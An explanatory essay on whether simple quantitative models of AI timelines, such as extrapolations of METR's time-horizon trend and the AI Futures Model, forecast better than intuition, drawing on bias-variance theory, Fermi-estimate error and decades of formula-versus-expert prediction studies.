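# The usefulness of simplified quantitative models of AI timelines

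## What AI timeline models are and what they leave out

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a defined milestone, such as the ability to do all the coding at an AI company. Forecasters usually give a probability distribution over dates instead of a single year. Some rely on intuition, weighing what they know without a written rule for combining considerations. Others build a quantitative model, an explicit set of equations and numbers that turns stated inputs into a forecast.

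These models are small, and their builders openly say that they leave things out. For example, Eli Lifland helped build the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). When he runs it with his preferred numbers, the median date for full automation of coding is late 2030. His all-things-considered forecast, which adjusts for what the model leaves out, has a median of mid-2032. He chose a later date mainly because he expects the model to contain mistakes that nobody has found yet, and because it has no separate term for a shortage of training data. The group also says that only some of the model's numbers are based on data and that the rest are guesses.

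People disagree sharply about whether a date of this kind is worth having. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by titotal, a computational physicist writing under a pseudonym, examines the AI Futures Project's earlier model, which has about 300 lines of code. titotal accepts toy models as an exercise, but objects to people "taking shoddy toy models seriously and basing life decisions on them". Lifland answered that the model was still the "least bad" one available, and that publishing it let others criticise it and build on it. The argument has since become more heated. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's director, as expecting an intelligence explosion (a self-reinforcing run of AI improving AI) "in 2027 after all". It also quotes a sceptic who finds that the newest evidence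 "is missing too much".

The disagreement raises three questions. The first is whether a forecaster does better with such a model than with intuition alone. The second is how to combine the two if both are useful, and Lifland's shift of about a year and a half is one way to do so. The third is whether a forecaster who knows that the model is flawed should publish its result.

### The simplest model

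The simplest timeline model in common use is a single equation that extends a trend measured by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. METR times people on a large set of mostly software tasks, has AI models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to each model's success rate as the tasks get longer. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. METR also publishes horizons at 80% success, which are much shorter. A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person 12 hours, however quickly the AI completes them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of about 4 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023), about 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025), and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

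If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady pace, its value at any later time is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/T)

where H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the time that has passed since, and T is the doubling time, the time the horizon takes to double. After one doubling time the exponent equals 1 and the horizon is twice its starting value; after two it is four times. H₀ and T are parameters, numbers the model needs before it can produce anything. To get a date out of it, the forecaster also picks the horizon H* that would count as reaching the milestone and solves for t:

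t = T × log₂(H*/H₀)

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed to get from the start to the target. If the start is 5 hours and the target is 160 hours, roughly a month of full-time work, the ratio is 32, or 2^5, so the target is five doublings away. The wait is 15 months if the doubling time is 3 months, 20 months if it is 4, and 35 months if it is 7.

Those three runs are a sensitivity analysis, which changes one assumption while holding the others fixed. A Monte Carlo simulation varies all the assumptions together. A computer runs the model many times, each time drawing every parameter at random from the range the forecaster thinks plausible, and the spread of the resulting dates is the forecast.

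The doubling time, T, affects the date most because it multiplies the number of doublings needed. Getting H₀ or H* wrong by a factor of two moves the date by one doubling time, but making T twice too long doubles the whole wait. Forecasters can still disagree widely about the target. titotal notes that two forecasters who worked on the AI 2027 timelines model set it at 1.5 months and 10 years for the same milestone. Those targets differ by a factor of 80, or a little over six doublings, which takes about two years at four months per doubling.

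Estimating T also takes judgement, even when the model is a one-line formula, because the result depends on which past period is extrapolated. On Lee's figures, the horizon grew 45-fold in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or one doubling every 5.3 months. Between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, it doubled twice in six months. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) describes making this choice in January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The long-run pace, a little under two doublings a year, implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised her median to 24 hours because recent doublings might have come faster.

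### Where the measurement stands

METR's original estimate was a doubling every seven months. After METR revised its task suite in January 2026, a forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. The post also predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, took up a sizeable share of spending on computation. If a figure from the news outlet The Information is right, growth had not slowed by late November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the figure as a doubling about every 3.6 months, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra able to finish tasks that take a person about a working week. At that pace, going from 40 hours to the 160-hour target in the example would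 take two doublings, or a little over seven months.

The starting value has since become much less certain. To place an AI model on the chart, METR needs both tasks that the model passes and tasks that it fails. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, and METR (2026) conceded that even the revised suite had relatively few tasks too hard for the latest models. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore came with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, so if each doubling takes 3.6 months, uncertainty about the starting point alone moves the forecast by 13 months. The series also has gaps because METR measures some models late and skips others, according to its *Task-Completion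 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

On 20 November 2026 METR published a new task suite and new results. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". The suite now has far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that the exponential trend continues where a computer can check the answer, but that models are weaker where the work calls for judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The longer tasks therefore fix less than they seem to. They extend the range the chart can measure, but someone forecasting the automation of AI research also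 needs to know about judgement-heavy work, which the doubling time does not describe.

### What the formula leaves out

Some of what timeline models leave out is already missing from the measurements they extrapolate. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* (2026) quotes METR's account of how its original tasks differ from real work: a computer scores all of them, none involves dealing with other agents, few require using a scarce resource sparingly, and few penalize a mistake.

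Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), estimates the gap between benchmark results and real work using data from OpenAI and Google on their internal AI use. At 80% success, he finds time horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the figure upward, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure. Part of that gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while a specialist in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. If the remaining gap were constant, it would only delay the forecast, and even the full factor of 33 amounts to five doublings, or 18 months at the latest pace. But Naam argues that the gap is widening, in which case the forecast's doubling time is wrong for real work.

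Then there is the shape of the curve. The AI Futures Project names three things that plain extrapolation of METR's trend misses:

- The inputs to AI progress, chiefly computing power but also staff and data, may grow more slowly as companies meet limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy. This would bend the curve down.
- AI may take over part of AI research and speed it up, which would bend the curve up.
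- Growth may be superexponential, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before, even without any such speed-up. The group's argument is that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, at which point the horizon has no upper limit. titotal disputes this.

Even a modest bend in the trend can change the forecast by several months. In the example with a first doubling of four months, the wait falls from 20 months to about 16 if each later doubling is 10% shorter than the last, and rises to about 24 if each is 10% longer.

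titotal's own list of missing factors is longer: the amount of available data, economic growth, regulation, total investment, how far the public takes up AI, and how many talented people work at AI companies and where. titotal does not recommend adding them. A modeller would have to predict each one and also how they act on one another, and METR's chart at the time had 11 data points to fit. It is also not quite true that the formula ignores these things. Whatever investment or talent did for progress in the years METR measured is already inside T. What the formula lacks is any way to represent a change in them.

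Other types of model use explicit terms where this one uses a trend. Compute-based models, the best known being Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report, estimate how much computation an AI would need to match people, usually by comparison with the human brain, and when developers will have that much. Many of them count effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms. Trend extrapolation extends a measured series, such as METR's. The AI Futures Project also extrapolates the revenue of leading AI companies, which was about $20 billion in late 2025 and growing about 4.1-fold a year, to reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. It acknowledges that growth in every earlier fast-growing technology sector levelled off. Models with research automation, such as the AI Futures Model, add a loop in which more capable AI does more of the research,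 which brings the next improvement sooner.

### Why a factor goes missing

Modellers leave out some factors because they think their effects are small. Thomas Kwa's eight-parameter model, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, has a loop of this kind but no parameter for how fast AI works on the tasks it has taken over. Kwa assumes that human labour on the remaining tasks will always limit the pace of research, so the AI's speed on its own tasks makes no difference. A sensitivity analysis can test this assumption, but someone must first add the factor to a version of the model.

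Modellers leave out other large factors because nobody can measure them. Kwa omits superexponential growth in the time horizon, although he reports that the parameter for it can move the AI Futures Model's date for full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. He suspects that the horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to determine the parameter. Such factors can become measurable. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project thought it unclear how much AI was speeding up AI research. By November 2026, METR had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and had an estimate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI.

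That number is still uncertain. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, and Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. The latest doubling time also comes from models that companies probably built with some help from AI, so a forecaster who adds a separate speed-up for that help counts part of its effect twice.

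Forecasters cannot list factors that nobody has thought of, so they can only make an allowance for them. The AI 2027 model gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder. Lifland allowed for unknown factors by setting his own median at 2030, which he later judged the better date. He has made a smaller allowance for the newer model because it has had more testing. One success is weak evidence for the size of such a correction, or even for its direction. Kokotajlo said of the newer model that he did not immediately know whether his own view should be earlier or later than its output.

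Intuition also leaves things out, and there is no list of what it omits. The AI Futures Project describes the intuitive method as taking in far too many arguments to go through one by one and deciding how they weigh against each other. Nobody can check afterwards which arguments counted. Irrelevant factors can also affect the result. The group points to a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the answers shifted greatly depending on whether researchers were asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or for the year that matched a given probability. In the discussion under titotal's critique, Ben West wrote that going by intuition has no "privileged epistemic status" and is one more method to compare with the rest. Another commenter, JWS, had already objected that a formal model can be worse than none, citing the economist Paul Samuelson's forecasts that Soviet output would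 overtake America's.

In December 2025, Kokotajlo's intuition was that full automation of coding could not be more than five years away. His group's model gave a later date, and he mostly went with the model. Readers who doubt that choice can see that the model has no separate term for training data, and they can replace the group's guesses for its parameters with their own. His intuition drew on a decade of watching the field, and he could say that it had served him well, but neither he nor his readers could say what it had left out.

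## Why omitting a factor can help or harm a forecast

A model that leaves out an important factor will usually be wrong on average, but adding the factor may not make the forecast more accurate. Each added factor requires estimating at least one more number, and a bad estimate can make the forecast worse than leaving the factor out would. Statisticians have an exact way to weigh these two sources of error.

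### Bias, variance and noise

Let Y be the date on which a milestone arrives and F a model's forecast of that date. Imagine many competent teams building the same model, each with its own sample of the data and its own guesses where the data run out. Their forecasts scatter around an average, F̄. Let μ be the forecast of someone who understood AI progress perfectly but could not foresee chance events. One team's error is then

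F − Y = (F − F̄) + (F̄ − μ) + (μ − Y)

F − F̄ is the distance between this team and the average team. F̄ − μ is the model's bias, the error that would remain if all the teams averaged their forecasts. μ − Y is the effect of chance. Squaring the sum gives three squares and some cross terms. The cross terms average zero, because the scatter and the chance events each average zero and have nothing to do with each other. That leaves

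expected squared error = variance + bias² + noise

where the variance is the average of (F − F̄)². Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, uses this split to show why a statistician who wants good predictions may choose a model that she knows to be wrong. Noise is the same for every model, so the comparison depends on the other two terms. Here are three invented models:

| Model | Bias (years) | Standard deviation (years) | Bias² + variance | Typical miss (years) |
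|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, minor omission | 2 | 3 | 4 + 9 = 13 | 3.6 |
| Fuller | 0 | 5 | 0 + 25 = 25 | 5.0 |
| Simple, major omission | 6 | 2 | 36 + 4 = 40 | 6.3 |

Omitting the factor reduces the error in the first row and increases it in the last. A simple model with a standard deviation of 3 years has a lower mean squared error than the fuller model, whose root-mean-square error is 5 years, as long as the simple model's bias is under 4 years, since 4² + 3² = 5². Squared error is the same for a forecast five years early as for one five years late, though someone preparing for the milestone might not consider them equally bad.

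Nobody can fill in this table for a real timeline model. A forecaster can get some idea of the variance by rerunning the model with other plausible inputs, or by asking other people for theirs. The bias stays unknown until the milestone arrives, and even then a single outcome gives only a rough estimate of it. A forecaster can therefore judge the variance that an extra factor adds much better than the bias that omitting it causes.

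According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Tom Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's compute-based model added a term for AI improving itself, and the median date moved from 2053 to 2043. If the term belongs in the model, leaving it out added a hidden bias of ten years, or 100 on the table's scale. A fuller model's forecasts could therefore vary much more and still be more accurate on average.

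### When leaving a factor out pays

For linear regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of factors, the trade-off has a formula. Shmueli takes it from work by Wu, Harris and McAuley. Leaving out q factors improves predictions when

q × σ² > S

σ² is the variance of the noise in one observation. The remainder at each data point is the part of the omitted factors' true contribution that the included factors can't reproduce, and S is the sum of the squared remainders. With one omitted factor and n data points, omitting the factor improves the forecast if its typical remainder is smaller than σ/√n. METR's chart had 11 data points when titotal wrote about it, so the threshold was 0.3σ. With 100 points the threshold would be 0.1σ, and including weaker factors would start to help.

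Omission therefore helps when data are few and noisy, when the factor has a weak effect or has varied little, and when it moves together with factors already in the model. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) show the effect of the amount of data in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*. They predicted house prices with a rule that uses only the most informative feature that distinguishes two houses. The rule predicted better than ordinary regression after 20 training examples but worse after 100.

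METR's early series met most of these conditions. Computing power, investment and staff all grew over the same years, so a trend based on time alone captures much of their combined influence. titotal was right, on that evidence, not to recommend adding these factors one by one.

But the formula assumes that future cases resemble past ones. A factor that barely changed during the years on the chart gets a small S, no matter how large its effect would be if it did change. AI did little of the research at AI companies in the early part of METR's series, so those data gave no statistical reason to include research automation. The same is true of strict regulation. If the forecast covers years unlike the past, a factor with a small effect in the data could still have a large effect on the date.

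Adding the factor won't necessarily improve the forecast either. More detail makes a model more reliable only if the new process is essential, well understood and reliably estimated (*Models and numbers*, 2021). Research automation seems essential, but it is doubtful that anyone understands it well or can estimate it reliably.

Longer models also contain more mistakes. *Mind the hubris* (Puy and Saltelli, 2022) cites a rate of 1 to 25 errors per 1,000 lines of code in commercial software. At that rate, the AI 2027 model, with about 300 lines, would contain up to seven errors, while an average global climate model, with 500,000 lines, would contain at least 500.

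### How errors combine when estimates multiply

Many forecasts are Fermi estimates, which multiply several rough guesses. One critic of long-range AI models used this method to estimate the number of car dealerships in the United States. The critic guessed that 300 million people each buy a car every five years, that a sale takes two hours of a salesperson's time, that a salesperson works 2,000 hours a year, and that a dealership employs ten salespeople. Those guesses imply 60 million sales and 120 million hours of work a year, and therefore 60,000 salespeople and 6,000 dealerships, but the critic gives the real number of dealerships as 60,000.

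Errors in a product multiply, so they are easiest to count in doublings. Suppose a model multiplies five factors, and each is independently either double or half its true value. Some of these errors usually cancel, so the typical total error grows with the square root of the number of factors. For five factors it is √5, or about 2.24 doublings, which puts the answer off by a factor of about 4.7. Of the 32 possible combinations, 20 put the answer off by a factor of 2, 10 by a factor of 8, and the 2 in which all five errors go in the same direction by a factor of 32.

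The dealership estimate missed by more than this because its errors all made it too low. Dealerships probably employ three to five salespeople, a sale probably takes four to six hours, and staff spend part of the day waiting for customers. Using four salespeople and five hours per sale raises the estimate to 37,500, and allowing for waiting would raise it further. The errors also had a common source, since the critic had never bought a car.

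Timeline forecasts run the same risk. Someone who is too impressed by current AI may set the starting horizon too high, the doubling time too short and the target too low, and all three errors make the forecast date earlier. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) describes a similar problem in estimates of how many civilisations the galaxy contains, which depend heavily on whether the person choosing the numbers is an optimist or a pessimist.

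Because growth is exponential, errors in the starting horizon and the target only add or remove a few doublings, but an error in the doubling time changes the time needed for every doubling.

The critic objects to using Fermi estimates for AI timelines because the reassuring figure of 4.7 depends on every input being roughly right. If the error in one input has no limit, neither does the error in the answer. Even a finite error in one input can account for almost all of the total. If four inputs are each off by a factor of 2 and the fifth by a factor of 1,000 (about ten doublings), the typical total error is a factor of more than 1,100. Making the other four inputs exact would only reduce it to 1,000.

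Sandberg and colleagues examine the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy as the product of seven factors. One factor is the share of suitable planets on which life begins, and they argue that scientific uncertainty about it spans some 200 orders of magnitude. With realistic uncertainty in every factor, they find a 52% probability that the expected number of civilisations is below one. The probability is still 41% when they set every factor except the share of planets on which life begins to the most optimistic value in the literature, with no uncertainty.

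This case also limits what the objection proves. "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a simpler example that multiplies nine factors, each of which could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for each gives one civilisation per billion stars, or about 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, and the chance of an empty galaxy is about 4 in 10^44. Drawing each factor at random from its range instead leaves the galaxy empty in 21% of runs. Both calculations use the same equation and the same knowledge, so the false confidence came from using single numbers. A forecaster can avoid it by carrying the uncertainty through the calculation, though the resulting range may be too wide to act on.

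Extra factors tend to widen the range further. Puy and Saltelli point out that k parameters can interact in 2^k − k − 1 ways, which is 4 for three parameters and 26 for five. The eight parameters in Kwa's model can interact in 247 ways. In *Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates*, Puy, Beneventano and colleagues (2022) generated more than two million artificial models and found that the spread of results usually grows as more parameters and interactions affect them, though not always.

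They also traced the growth through a model of leaking nuclear waste, in which radioactive material passes from a store, through a buffer and then rock, to people. The number of influential parameters rose from one to six along the way, and uncertainty increased most where the material entered the rock. They conclude that regulators should limit what leaves the buffer rather than the dose people eventually receive. An AI forecaster could similarly forecast an early milestone, such as the automation of coding, without trying to forecast everything that might follow.

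A forecast can improve even when its range widens. If the small model's range was narrow only because the model treated an uncertain factor as fixed, the wider range reflects the forecaster's uncertainty more accurately. Adding the factor makes the forecast worse when the forecaster estimates it so poorly that the central date ends up further from the truth.

### Why crude weights can be enough

A forecaster can also keep all the factors without working out exactly how much each one matters. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes reports that formulas that weighted each factor equally predicted better than expert judges in several studies.

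Different weightings of the same variables can produce similar scores. Suppose the right formula is X + 2Y, where X and Y are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. Swapping the weights to get 2X + Y produces scores that still correlate 0.80 with the right ones, because the two formulas have a covariance of 2 + 2 = 4 and each has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5. Equal weights raise the correlation to 0.95. But getting the sign of Y wrong and using X − 2Y gives a correlation of −0.60. Most of a formula's accuracy therefore comes from choosing the right variables and knowing the direction of each one's effect.

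Estimating precise weights takes a lot of data. According to Dawes, they need 15 to 20 observations per factor to outperform equal weights, so a model with five factors needs 75 to 100. Noisy data can make the requirement far larger. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, relays a calculation that an investor choosing among 50 assets would need about 500 years of data to be confident of beating an equal split.

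Parpart and colleagues prove that Bayesian inference produces equal weights when the forecaster knows the sign of each weight and starts from an assumption about the weights so strong that no data can shift it. They then tested weaker versions of this assumption on 20 datasets. An intermediate strength, which lets the data adjust the weights somewhat, predicted best in all 20. Ordinary regression also beat equal weights once the researchers gave both methods the right signs. In earlier comparisons, both methods had to learn the signs from the data, so regression, the more flexible method, could get them wrong. These results support using weak data cautiously rather than discarding it. *Robust priors for regularized regression* turns this idea into a procedure that starts from a crude rule and moves away from it as far as the data justify.

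Dawes requires the forecaster to know which variables matter and in which direction, and to put them on a common scale. Each variable's effect must also keep the same direction whatever values the other variables take. More computing power should speed up AI progress in any circumstances, but wider public use of AI may not meet this last condition, because it could bring in investment or provoke regulation, depending on the politics of the time.

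Another difficulty is that Dawes judges formulas by correlation, and forecasts that are all ten years late can correlate perfectly with the true dates. He defends this measure by arguing that most decisions involve picking the best of several candidates, such as applicants to a graduate school. But someone forecasting an AI milestone has one case and needs a date. Equal weights might help to judge which of several milestones will come first, but they cannot provide the doubling time.

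### When the missing term changes the shape of the curve

Some omissions give the whole equation the wrong form, which statisticians call structural error. Suppose METR's time horizon follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at 100 hours. At a horizon of five hours, growth has lost only 5% of its initial pace, far too little to detect in noisy data. A forecaster who assumes exponential growth with a doubling time of four months expects the horizon to reach 160 hours in 20 months. To account for the model's roughness, the forecaster then allows any doubling time from 2 to 20 months, which widens the forecast to between 10 and 100 months. Every run of the simulation still gives a date, although the horizon will never reach 160 hours. No range of doubling times, however wide, can fix this. Superexponential growth causes the opposite problem, since no constant doubling time can reproduce it.

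Statisticians represent the missing piece with a term of its own:

observation = m(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise

Here m is the model, x is the conditions, θ is the parameters, and δ is the discrepancy, meaning the error that remains even with the right parameters. If the modeller leaves out δ, the fitting procedure shifts θ to compensate. The model can then fit past data well but predict poorly outside the range of that data.

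*Embedded Model Error Representation for Bayesian Model Calibration* (2018) shows that extra data points shrink the uncertainty band around a prediction that may still be wrong. A forecaster who fitted the wrong curve to a longer METR series would become more confident without becoming more accurate.

Li and Xiong (2026) point out in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* that an unrestricted discrepancy term δ can make any value of θ fit perfectly, so the data cannot be used to tell which value is right. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) found that a flexible discrepancy term gave correct predictions within the range of their data, but they also needed realistic prior knowledge about the discrepancy to recover the true parameters.

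With enough such knowledge, extrapolation can succeed. Li and Xiong restrict the average size of the discrepancy over parts of the data, and report accurate predictions of how mirrors in chip-making machines behave at temperatures far above those in their data. But their method estimates physical parameters, which have true values outside the model, rather than tuning parameters, which exist only to make a model work. The doubling time is closer to a tuning parameter, because it summarises what companies spent and discovered over a certain period, and no physical law keeps it constant.

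Even so, a modeller who knows that something is missing may predict best by leaving it out. *Considering discrepancy when calibrating a mechanistic electrophysiology model* (2020) compares several ways of allowing for the error in models of electrical activity in cells. These methods generally represented the uncertainty better, but in some cases ignoring the error gave the most accurate predictions. A poor estimate of the missing term adds variance to the predictions.

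Another approach is to vary the equation along with its parameters. Puy and colleagues did this when estimating how much water farmers need for irrigation. About 50 equations exist for one step of the calculation, and two of the most popular can differ by a factor of two or more. When they picked one of those two at random for each run of the simulation, the results spread much more widely than with either equation alone. A timeline forecaster could do the same with exponential, superexponential and levelling-off curves. The forecaster would have to judge how probable each curve is, and the method covers only the shapes that somebody has thought of.

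### Putting numbers on what nobody understands

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, raised a more basic objection to Cotra's 2020 report. He argued that people who do not understand a process cannot estimate its parts, and that no way of combining their estimates will produce a good number.

A model can give useful predictions even when its explanation is wrong or missing. Shmueli gives the example of Ptolemaic astronomy, which navigators kept using long after astronomers had disproved its claim that the Earth is at the centre of the universe. Similarly, a forecaster can extend the trend in METR's horizon by a few months without knowing why the horizon doubles. These predictions are based on repeated observation. Everyday experience can also inform an estimate, though less precisely. For example, someone who has never bought a car may still guess the number of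 dealerships to within a factor of ten.

The objection is much stronger where neither exists. Nobody has watched life begin on a sample of planets, and nobody can measure how much computation human-level AI requires before someone builds it. Averaging several guesses at such a quantity reduces the variance, but if all the guesses rest on the same mistaken reasoning, the average keeps the bias.

Intuitive forecasts have the same limit. Anyone who expects human-level AI by 2035 implicitly assumes that the computation it needs will be available by then, and leaving that assumption unwritten does not make it more accurate. Intuitive forecasts also have bias and variance. The researchers' survey answers shifted with the wording of a question, which gives some indication of how large the variance can be.

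Intuition would have an advantage if experts knew something about AI that they could not express as a parameter. A mechanic may hear what is wrong with an engine without being able to explain how, because the mechanic has heard hundreds of engines and found out each time whether the diagnosis was right. No one has seen AI research become fully automated, and experts have had far less feedback on their intuitions about a date decades away than on their intuitions about what current systems can do. If the objection is right about the distant date, forecasters should be very unsure of that date with or without a model, and should favour plans that work across a wide range of dates.

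## Formulas against human judges in controlled comparisons

Since the 1920s, researchers have compared how accurately formulas and experts predict the same outcomes. The formulas usually did at least as well, although most were much cruder than an AI timeline model. People have done as well as formulas in some fields, including medical diagnosis and forecasts of COVID-19 cases.

### Meehl and the early studies

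The psychologist Paul Meehl collected the first comparisons in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He distinguished the information used to make a prediction from the method of combining it. A clinician combines the information mentally, as a forecaster relying on unstructured intuition does, while a mechanical method follows a written rule that always gives the same answer for the same inputs.

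The earliest study concerned parole. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe how the sociologist Ernest Burgess examined the records of 3,000 offenders in Illinois. He listed 21 facts about each one, such as age and previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Prison psychiatrists also made predictions, and Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes Meehl's figures for two of them. When the psychiatrists predicted success on parole, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, compared with 76% for the count. When they predicted failure, they were right only 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 69% for the count. The psychiatrists could also set doubtful cases aside, while the count covered every offender.

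Experts often had much more information than the formula. In a study of 162 first-year students at the University of Minnesota, a clerk used a formula to predict grades from two numbers, school rank and an aptitude test score. Counsellors had both numbers, several other tests, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. The clerk's predictions correlated 0.45 with the men's grades and 0.70 with the women's, while the counsellors' correlated 0.35 and 0.69. Meehl did not consider the difference statistically significant, but the interviews and extra tests evidently did not make the counsellors more accurate than the formula.

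The early study that most resembles an AI timeline model tested a scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. The scale had 30 items, some of them vague impressions of a patient's character, and the researcher set the weights by judgement after reading earlier studies. Based on the hit rates in Grove and Meehl, the scale put about 81% of the 343 patients in the right outcome category, compared with about 45% for the hospital's psychiatrists. The psychiatrists' figure is probably somewhat inflated, because the staff who assessed the results may have known their predictions. A formula can therefore do well even when its inputs are impressions and its weights are educated guesses, if the items are relevant.

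Meehl found 16 to 20 usable studies, depending on how strict he was. In all but one, the formula was about as accurate as the clinicians or more so. He was cautious about the result, since nearly all the studies tested predictions of one of three things: success in training, return to crime, or recovery from serious mental illness. Some also included little information about the clinicians' skill.

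### What the meta-analyses found

William Grove later led a much larger count, which he and his colleagues published in full as *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). They looked for every study in English since the 1920s that predicted something about health or human behaviour and gave results for both a human and a mechanical method. They rejected studies in which the two methods were applied to different people, because one method might have had easier cases. They also rejected studies in which the clinician and the formula each had information the other lacked. In most of the 136 remaining studies, the clinicians had all the information used in the formula and more. In the rest, they had the same information.

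Grove and Meehl counted a study as a clear win only if the gap in accuracy was at least as large as the one between 50% and 60% correct. Formulas won 64 studies by that standard, clinicians won 8, and the other 64 were close. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Depending on how Grove's team analysed the data, formulas clearly won between 33% and 47% of the studies.

The eight wins for clinicians had no obvious feature in common. Grove and Meehl attribute them to chance and to the clinicians having more information than the formula. Experience and years of training made little difference to how well clinicians did against the formula.

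Grove and Meehl also argue that a tie should count in the formula's favour, because a formula costs less to use than a trained professional. That argument is weaker for AI timelines, because building a model can take months, while an expert can give a date in a few minutes. A timeline model that is only as accurate as intuition would need some other benefit to justify the work, such as letting other people check its assumptions.

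Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues (2006), in *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, found 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners from 56 years of research. Across the 48 comparisons in their strictest selection, statistical methods were 13% more accurate than clinicians. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, reports that 52% of those comparisons favoured the statistical method, 38% were about equal and 10% favoured the clinician. The advantage varied with the kind of prediction, the type of formula and the amount of information available. These results agree with those of Grove's team but are not fully independent evidence, since both groups searched much of the same older literature.

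### Why formulas win on average

Recht argues that formulas win almost by definition once researchers score predictions by their average accuracy. Suppose 100 offenders have identical records and 80 of them go on to reoffend. A forecaster gives each of them the same probability p of reoffending, and the score is the squared difference between p and the outcome, which is 1 for reoffending and 0 otherwise. The average score, where lower is better, is

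0.8 × (1 − p)² + 0.2 × p² = (p − 0.8)² + 0.16

The score is lowest when p is 0.8, the rate for the group. An expert can do better only by knowing something missing from the records, as in Meehl's example of a regular cinema-goer who has just broken a leg.

Nobody knows the 80% in advance, so it has to be estimated from earlier cases, which works only if there are enough of them and the new cases are similar. Recht adds that the question must have few possible answers and that the data must be machine-readable. Even where these conditions hold at first, formulas go out of date. Recht notes that some medical risk scores stay in use for decades although they lose their value within years. If the new cases are completely different from the old ones, neither the formula nor the expert can predict them reliably.

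### How crude a formula can be

Dawes wanted to know how badly chosen the weights could be before a formula lost its advantage. A proper linear model uses the weights that best fit the outcome, while an improper one uses other weights, which may be equal, random, or copied from an expert. One of his examples predicts a couple's happiness by subtracting how often they argue from how often they make love. In a sample of 42 couples, all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they made love, but only 2 of the 30 happy couples did.

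For the comparison with human judges, Dawes used five sets of predictions:

- Twenty-nine clinical psychologists used 11 scores from a personality questionnaire to judge whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was neurotic or psychotic.
- Eighty graduate students at the University of Illinois used 10 measures to predict the grades of 90 first-year psychology students there.
- Forty-one students at the University of Oregon predicted the same grades.
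- Oregon's admissions committee rated applicants, and Dawes compared its ratings with the ones that teachers later gave the students. His formulas used a test score, earlier grades and how selective each student's college was.
- In a laboratory task, people estimated the value of ellipses from their size, shape and shade, and learned the right answer after each attempt.

The correlations between the predictions and the outcomes were as follows:

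| Prediction | Judges | Model of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by teachers | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

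A model of a judge is a linear formula fitted to the judge's predictions. In all five rows, it predicted the outcome better than the judge did. The usual explanation is that the formula applies the judge's policy the same way every time, whereas the order of the cases and other distractions affect a person.

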